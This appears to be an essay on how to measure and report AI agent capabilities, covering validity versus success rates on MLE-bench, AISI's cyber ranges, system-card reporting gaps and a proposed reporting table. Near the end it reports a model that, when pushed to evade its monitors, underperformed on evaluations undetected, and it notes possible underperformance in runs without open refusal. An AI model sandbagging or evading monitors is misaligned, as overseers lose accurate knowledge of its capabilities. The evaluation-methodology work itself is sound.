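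*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested whether agents can do machine-learning engineering without help. OpenAI researchers built the benchmark and proposed it as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent gets the data, a graphics processor and 24 hours, and must submit a file of predictions. The submission is valid if the grader can score it, and it wins a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human teams. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, that means the top 10%.

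In October 2024, the best agent, o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, made a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts and won a medal in 16.9%. About two thirds of its attempts therefore produced a valid submission but no medal. By January 2026, an agent called ML-Master 2.0 made a valid submission in 95.6% of attempts and won a medal in 56.4% (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*).

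The medal rate rose 3.3-fold. Since only valid submissions can win medals, we can split that gain into two factors:

56.4 / 16.9 = (95.6 / 82.8) × (59.0 / 20.4) ≈ 1.15 × 2.9.

The first factor is the rise in validity, and the second is the rise in the conditional success rate, here the share of valid submissions that won a medal, from 20.4% to 59.0%. If every o1-preview submission had been valid and the additional valid ones had won medals at the same rate as the rest, its medal rate would have risen only to 20.4%.

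A validity rate of 82.8% can rise by a factor of at most 1.21, so any threefold gain in success from that starting point had to come mainly from better submissions. That breakdown by itself is therefore not evidence that high validity led to the jump, although the result looks like the predicted pattern, in which a model with high validity and low success improves sharply by making better decisions.

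The size of the increase also depends on what counts as success. The share of attempts that won gold only doubled, from 9.4% to 19.6%. An earlier version of ML-Master had already won gold in 17.3% of attempts, so most of the later progress was in silver and bronze medals.

*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, August 2026) reports the highest scores since then: medals in 80.0% of the competitions for its system PRAXIST and 73.3% for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. PRAXIST made a very large number of attempts, and its figure uses the best-scoring attempt in each competition among those that passed an integrity check. In 2024, extra attempts alone raised o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. The paper therefore does not compare its results with the public leaderboard.

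### Agents with similar validity

Zhu and colleagues also list published results for other agents, including Baidu's FM Agent, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FM Agent*. The table shows six agents, ordered by medal rate.

| Agent | Model | Valid submissions | Medals | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 29.3% | 31% |
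| AIRA-dojo | o3 | 97.5% | 31.6% | 32% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 53.3% | 35.1% | 66% |
| FM Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.9% | 43.6% | 45% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 95.6% | 56.4% | 59% |

Across the ten agents in the full list with complete results, validity and medal rates have a rank correlation of 0.61, close to the 0.65 for the models in AgentBoard. Among the six agents with validity above 90%, the correlation is −0.2. Six agents are too few for a reliable estimate, but their medal rates range from 29% to 56%, and the validity rate does not indicate which agents have the highest medal rates.

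Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE and in two general-purpose harnesses, MLAB and OpenHands, and found large differences between them. Validity was 44.3% in MLAB, 52.0% in OpenHands and 54.9% in AIDE, and the medal rates were 0.8%, 4.4% and 8.7%, respectively. Agents in MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, but AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or it had produced 500 solutions. The low medal rate in MLAB therefore partly reflected poor elicitation.

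The next table splits the gain in medals for four comparisons.

| Comparison | Gain in medals | Factor from validity | Factor from medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview in AIDE to ML-Master 2.0 | 3.3× | 1.15 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, from MLAB to AIDE | 11× | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| AIDE, from GPT-4o to o1-preview | 1.9× | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ML-Master to ML-Master 2.0 | 1.9× | 1.02 | 1.9 |

The second row is very rough, because MLAB's 0.8% represents only about two medals. The last two rows test the prediction best. GPT-4o had a validity rate of 54.9% and the first ML-Master had 93.3%, yet the newer agent almost doubled the medal rate in both cases. The gain over GPT-4o came mainly from more valid submissions, while the gain over the first ML-Master came mainly from better ones.

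ML-Master gained more in percentage points (27 against 8), but it also started from a higher medal rate. The comparison is also loose because GPT-4o and o1-preview used the same harness, whereas ML-Master 2.0 had a new model, a new way of managing its notes, and lessons drawn from 407 other Kaggle competitions. When Zhu and colleagues removed those lessons in a single run on the 22 easiest competitions, medals fell from 16 to 12, while valid submissions stayed at 21.

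A validity rate for final outputs also measures more than formatting. GPT-4o in AIDE submitted nothing in 29.3% of attempts and an invalid file in 15.8%. For o1-preview, the figures were 1.6% and 15.6%, so o1-preview's higher validity rate came almost entirely from submitting something more often. Some agents never submitted because they made the engineering mistake of running commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk. Agents could check their files with a validation tool as often as they liked, but did not always use it.

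### More valid submissions, fewer golds

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately raised an agent's validity rate. They trained a small model to predict what a program will print, including error messages and scores, before it runs. In a method called Fusion, the agent writes four programs, reads the predicted output of each and combines the programs into a new one. They compared Fusion with plain AIDE on 17 of the easier MLE-bench competitions, with three eight-hour runs each.

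| Result | Plain AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 78.4% | 96.1% |
| Runs with any medal | 11 of 51 | 11 of 51 |
| Runs with a gold medal | 6 of 51 | 3 of 51 |
| Average share of leaderboard entries beaten | 36.9% | 47.2% |
| The same, for valid submissions only | 47.0% | 49.1% |

Success, measured by gold medals, fell by half as validity rose, from six golds to three. That is a difference of only three medals, and the golds were concentrated in a few competitions. One competition supplied 17 of the 31 golds won by the six agents in the study, while twelve produced none.

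Fusion's average share of entries beaten, counting invalid submissions as zero, was 1.28 times as high. Higher validity contributed a factor of 1.23 and better valid submissions only 1.04. An average like this rises a lot when mediocre submissions replace invalid ones. But a dangerous capability evaluation usually tests whether the agent can reach a high threshold, which mediocre submissions don't meet.

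In a more controlled test, Ko and colleagues had the agent write four programs from each of 153 starting points. When they picked one at random, it produced a valid submission 26.1% of the time and beat 10.9% of entries on average. When they favoured programs that the small model predicted would work, those figures rose to 41.9% and 16.4%. Valid submissions beat about 39% of entries, compared with 42% under random selection, so the whole gain came from validity. This supports the competing view that low validity leaves room for quick gains, at least on an average score.

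### From half an attack to a whole one

On AISI's 32-step cyber range, The Last Ones, models went from partial progress to full success. The agent starts without any passwords and must move through about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones.

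In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three in ten attempts, and a later version finished in six in ten.

Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so budget doesn't explain the difference between them. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised its score.

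### Fitting a constant chance per step

The model with a constant chance p per step also links the completion rate to the average number of steps. An agent that stops at its first failure completes on average

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

steps. Solving for p and then calculating p³² gives the predicted completion rates in the table.

| Model | Average steps | Chance per step | Predicted completion | Observed completion |
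|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both predictions are too high, but ten runs are not enough to reject the model. An agent with a true completion rate of 22% would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time, and one with a rate of 46% would complete three or fewer about 24% of the time.

The averages are also uncertain. Under the model, the number of steps varies so much from run to run that an average of 16 over ten runs has a standard error of about 3.6 steps. Moving the average up or down by that amount would change Opus 4.6's predicted completion rate to about 35% or 11%.

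The failed runs suggest another explanation. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The seven failed runs therefore averaged nearly 18 steps, whereas the model predicts an average between 13 and 14. The agent got further than expected on average in these runs and still didn't finish, so some of the later steps were probably harder than the early ones.

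An extreme version of this idea fits both results better. Suppose both agents always pass the first 16 steps, the 17th is hard, and any agent that passes it also passes the rest. If Opus 4.6 never passes the hard step, it averages 16 steps and finishes no runs. If Mythos Preview passes it 37.5% of the time, it averages 22 steps and finishes 37.5% of its runs, close to the observed three in ten. We chose the position of the hard step to fit the data, so the fit doesn't prove that such a step exists. But the example shows that an agent can average 16 steps without finishing any runs.

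In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, also stalled partway, after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. AISI points out that the step counts don't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. A validity rate for the commands at that step could at least show whether malformed commands were part of the problem.

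### Sudden completions on two other ranges

In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that within weeks, a later version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that large jumps do not always require a new model release. A developer that tests only at each release could miss such a jump.

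These jumps are hard to measure with so few runs. On The Last Ones, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs, and AISI later reported three of ten. Two equally good models would still show a gap as large as zero versus three completions in ten about a fifth of the time. They would show a gap as large as Opus 4.6's zero versus the later Mythos Preview's six only about 1% of the time, so that improvement was very probably real.

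The largest jump came on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

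Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the test as AISI ran it, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even so, completions went from none to all between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The progress score could have warned developers of this jump if GPT-5.6 Sol regularly came close to the end in its failed runs, but even a good progress score would have given little notice if the model always stopped near the start.

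### The missing comparison group

We know about MLE-bench and The Last Ones partly because their scores rose so much. Published results favour such cases, since developers have more reason to announce an agent that sets a record than one that does no better than its predecessor. So a list of high-validity models that later improved can't show that validity predicts improvement.

Suppose 100 models have high validity and low success, another 100 have low validity and equally low success, and 70 in each group improve sharply within a year. Someone could collect 70 examples of high validity followed by sharp improvement, even though validity had no predictive value. To tell whether validity predicts improvement, we would also need to know about the 30 high-validity models that did not improve and all 100 low-validity models.

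MLE-bench nearly provides a suitable pair. AIRA-dojo with o3 and R&D-Agent with GPT-5 have similar medal rates, 31.6% and 35.1%, but very different validity rates, 97.5% and 53.3%. Researchers could rerun each harness with its model's successor and see which gains more. They would first need to find out why R&D-Agent's validity is so low. Its rate was equal to 40 of the 75 competitions in all three runs, which suggests a systematic cause, such as a type of competition the harness could not handle, rather than occasional formatting mistakes.

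Evaluators could add older models to the comparison group, such as Qwen2.5-Max, which never forfeited a chess game but won none. They would have to include results from these models' successors, whether or not the successors had improved.

Changed budgets also complicate comparisons on MLE-bench. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24 raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found no clear difference when they gave GPT-4o a second graphics processor or none at all, and in the logs they checked, it never tried to use the second one. Newer agents may make better use of extra hardware, so hardware differences may still affect comparisons between 2024 and 2026 results.

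General trends may also predict some of the gains. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. A developer could have forecast better scores on The Last Ones from that trend without counting valid commands. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than the trend, but no published comparison yet shows that a validity rate would have helped predict this.

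## Reporting the numbers so that a safety decision can use them

Outside researchers need counts of refused, invalid and successful runs to compare successive models in this way. They depend mainly on system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports some results very clearly. In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser and must turn one into an attack that reads and copies a secret. Anthropic reports "245 full exploits out of 250 trials", with five trials for each of 50 types of crash. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, it reports full exploits in 52.4% of trials and at least half credit in 87.2%. Since a trial can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, readers can work out that 12.8% of Opus 5's trials earned no credit, 34.8% earned half credit and 52.4% earned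 full credit.

For ExploitBench, Anthropic also names the harness and the limit of 300 turns. Mythos 5.1 showed 11.80 of the 16 capabilities on average, and 12.61 when the harness prompted it to continue after it stopped early. It produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs across both conditions combined, so readers can't tell how much the prompting raised the success rate.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. By itself, this could mean a full exploit in every run or one for every flaw across several runs. A summary of OpenAI's results on noze's company blog, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists a score of 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench labelled June–August 2026, so readers need to know which version a score refers to.

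Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can analyse programs without their source code. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four, so its failures must be concentrated in tasks that it almost always fails.

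OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives refusal rates for fixed sets of jailbreaks with 95% confidence intervals. For attackers who adapt to the model's answers, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A capability evaluation instead needs the chance that the model completes the task in at least one of n attempts.

Anthropic reports refusals less precisely. It ran several biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. It says this version occasionally refused or underperformed "on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks", but doesn't give the fraction. Similarly, Bowen and colleagues pointed out in early 2025 that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without stating how often those versions refused.

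One of the card's charts, on an RNA design task, also leaves out attempts that scored below the median human. Each model made eight attempts, and readers can't tell how many were left out, or whether those attempts produced poor designs or nothing usable.

The card's chapters on dangerous capabilities do not count invalid runs or give scores for random or idle agents. Anthropic does compare the RNA results with those of 57 people, and the predictions about virus shells with those of a standard protein model used without adjustment.

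Google has published less in the past. Bowen and colleagues point out that, for Gemini 1.5, it reported that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google described many tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and that Anthropic did the same in several cases.

Outside evaluators provide some of the missing context. A chart from AISI, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, plots progress on The Last Ones against tokens used and marks the best attempts separately. METR (2026) concludes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and says it based this mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

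### What the STREAM standard covers

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It concerns how well a report describes a test, and a report on a poor test could still meet it. The summary checklist has six parts:

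- **Threat:** the danger the test relates to, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and an example question with a response.
- **Test and scoring:** the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how the graders worked and how far they agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the techniques used to bring out the model's ability.
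- **Performance:** typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** human scores and how the evaluators obtained them, or an explanation of why there are none and another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusions, what would have proved them wrong, forecasts of future performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

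The checklist mentions neither invalid outputs nor chance baselines. A developer could explain how invalid outputs were treated when answering the question about scoring, but doesn't have to. The checklist asks for another point of comparison only when there is no human baseline, and a chance baseline could then serve as one.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.221 for experts, which gives readers a human comparison but no chance level. The missing chance level matters little here because guessing scores close to zero, but it would matter on a four-option test.

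McCaslin and colleagues invite others to improve the standard, and expect it to extend fairly easily to fields such as cybersecurity. Adding two questions to the standard would close these gaps. The first is how many outputs were refusals, invalid or lost to technical faults, and how the evaluators scored them. The second is what a random, constant or idle policy would score.

### A filled-in table for an invented evaluation

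Suppose evaluators test a model on the four-milestone cyber range. Before they start, the developer decides to add safeguards unless the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is below 5%. A run is invalid, and the harness ends it, if the agent sends five commands in a row that fail to parse, name a missing tool, or leave out an argument.

The first test uses the model version the developer plans to release. The second uses a version trained not to refuse and a harness that adds missing brackets and quotation marks. The last column shows results for a policy that picks valid commands at random from a published menu.

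| | First test | Second test | Random valid commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Planned release | Trained not to refuse | None |
| Harness | Standard parser | Parser that repairs punctuation | Menu of 40 commands |
| Budget per run | 10 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 1,000 commands |
| Runs | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Runs repeated after a server fault | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Refused runs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
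| Invalid runs: unparseable commands | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Invalid runs: missing tool or argument | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Validity rate, as a share of runs not refused | 75% (135 of 180) | 95% (190 of 200) | 100% |
| Success rate, as a share of all runs (95% interval) | 1.5% (0.3–4.3%) | 8.0% (4.6–12.7%) | 0% (0–0.4%) |
| Runs that reached no milestone | 35% | 5% | 78% |
| Runs that stopped after finding the server | 30% | 26% | 22% |
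| Runs that stopped after logging in | 26% | 42% | 0% |
| Runs that stopped after gaining administrator rights | 7.5% | 19% | 0% |
| Runs that copied the file | 1.5% | 8% | 0% |
| Progress score | 28% | 50% | 5.5% |

The first test can't rule out a success rate above 5%, because the agent refused 20 of the runs and sent too many malformed commands in another 45. If all 65 had succeeded, the success rate would have been 34%. If the developer published only the first test's success rate, with an interval that ends at 4.3%, the model would seem to need no extra safeguards. The second test shows that it does need them under the developer's rule.

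The second test also shows that the valid runs in the first were not representative of the rest. Only 3 of those 135 runs succeeded, a rate that would produce about four successes in 200 valid runs, but the second test produced 16. Malformed commands may have ended some of the most promising runs, or the planned release may have performed below its ability in runs where it didn't openly refuse.

Because the second test changes both the model and the harness, it doesn't show which change mattered more. The developer can still use the result to decide about safeguards, since an attacker might get around both obstacles. To find the cause, the evaluators would need to make one change at a time.

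The random policy found the server in 22% of runs, so reaching that milestone alone is weak evidence of hacking skill. The random policy never logged in, while the agent did so in 69% of runs in the second test.

A table like this reveals little that would help an attacker. If a milestone's name would give away a dangerous method, the developer can leave the name out of the public report, give it to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for sensitive details.

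### Reading validity and success together

The success rate is high or low relative to the developer's threshold, and evaluators should also check that it exceeds the chance baseline. For a decision about safeguards, validity is high enough if counting every invalid run as a success would leave the success rate on the same side of the threshold. Evaluators can apply the same test to refusals but should count them separately from invalid runs, because refusals need a different remedy.

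| Validity | Success | Likely meaning | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has the capability | Harder tasks |
| High | Low | The agent makes proper attempts and fails | More attempts, a larger budget and stronger elicitation |
| Low | High | The agent succeeds despite many invalid commands, or the grader is wrong | An audit of the successes, then a repaired format |
| Low | Low | The test hasn't shown what the model can do | A repaired format, with a control |

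When both rates are high, evaluators still need to find out how much more the model can do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR would have needed more hard tasks to do so through testing alone.

High validity with low success is the combination that most resembles a real lack of skill, but doesn't prove one. Evaluators should look at where runs stop and whether the agent gave up. Urging Mythos 5.1 to continue on ExploitBench added less than one capability on average, so giving up early probably lowered its score only slightly. Kang and colleagues found a much larger effect for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, although their harness did more than urge the model to continue.

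The agent may also be failing on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. Clean transcripts full of valid commands are therefore weak evidence of honest effort, although the result doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks would be a stronger check.

Low validity with high success usually appears when evaluators measure validity per command and the harness allows retries, as with GPT-4 in AgentBoard's simulated science laboratory. Evaluators should first confirm that the grader isn't passing empty or incorrect results. If the successes are real, they show that the agent has the capability, and fixing the format shows how much more often it could succeed or how many fewer commands each success could take.

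When the validity and success rates are both low, as in the first test of the invented evaluation, developers should not use the result to rule out the capability. If success stays low once nearly all runs are valid, the result belongs in the high-validity, low-success row, and the evaluators can turn to budgets and elicitation.

Bowen and colleagues propose a similar grid that combines a model's capability without safeguards and how it refuses when safeguards are in place. They argue that a model that is capable but refuses reliably may be safe to offer through a restricted online service, but not to release for public download. Evaluators need both grids because the developer must know what the model can do before judging how much depends on its refusals.

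### Choosing the headline number in advance

A developer with more scores has more chances to pick a flattering one. Anthropic reports that, of the models it tested, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. Reporting only the first result would make the model look unusually helpful, while reporting only the second would make it look unusually easy to misuse.

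Developers can limit this freedom by naming the headline score and its threshold before the test. Anthropic came close to this with its RNA task. It found that two newer scores distinguished recent models better, but it kept its thresholds tied to the two original scores and used the newer ones only qualitatively. STREAM includes a question for the same purpose, about what would prove a conclusion wrong and whether the developer registered this in advance.

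A report should name both the score and the value that would trigger action. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's second biological threshold, but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed it. Anthropic had been more specific about one measure of automated AI research. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it judged that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on a test of diagnosing real problems in Anthropic's systems.

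A developer can also change the apparent trend by changing which tests it reports. In July 2026, Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 5. Its September card for Mythos 5.1 omits one of them, CyScenarioBench, and reports the other four. There can be good reasons to drop a test. For example, Anthropic retired an older one, CyberGym, because models had nearly reached the maximum score. But readers can follow a trend only if the developer explains each change and, where possible, reports old and new results together.

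Anthropic reported scores on both the old and new versions of the Virology Capabilities Test when it updated the test for newer models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and 0.59, so the update reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and readers can judge that for themselves because it published all four scores.

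### Partial scores and false alarms

Partial scores can overstate how dangerous a model is. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, models try to find a flaw in software and exploit it, with scores from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking control of the program. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored above zero in 79–80% of trials. On roughly 830 targets, they earned the top score 4, 13 and 17 times, respectively. A safety threshold based on any partial credit would have flagged all three models without showing the fourfold rise in full control.

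A partial score can justify more testing or a closer look by experts, but it is a poor reason to declare a model dangerous. In a test of whether models can design DNA that evades safety screening, every model earned full marks on two of the five criteria, but Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic warns that the scorer may accept designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would, and it plans to retire the test.

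More testing reduces risk only if the developer tightens security in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra. An alarm provides little protection if the developer releases the model while testing continues. STREAM's question about the time allowed for interpreting results helps readers see whether the developer left enough time for follow-up tests.

### When almost every command is valid

Publishing a validity rate of 99% or 100% may seem pointless if current models rarely make invalid calls. Scores near the maximum can even mislead by hiding differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The gap became clear on harder tests such as ExploitBench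 and ExploitGym.

A validity rate that is always close to 100% therefore doesn't belong in the headline, but it is still an easy check on the harness, because evaluators can count invalid commands from logs they already have. Configuration errors do reach published reports, as in September 2026, when OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. Many such errors leave every command valid, so a high rate doesn't prove that the test worked. But if the rate falls from 99% to 80% when evaluators switch to a new model, they should look for a fault in the harness before comparing the two models' success rates.
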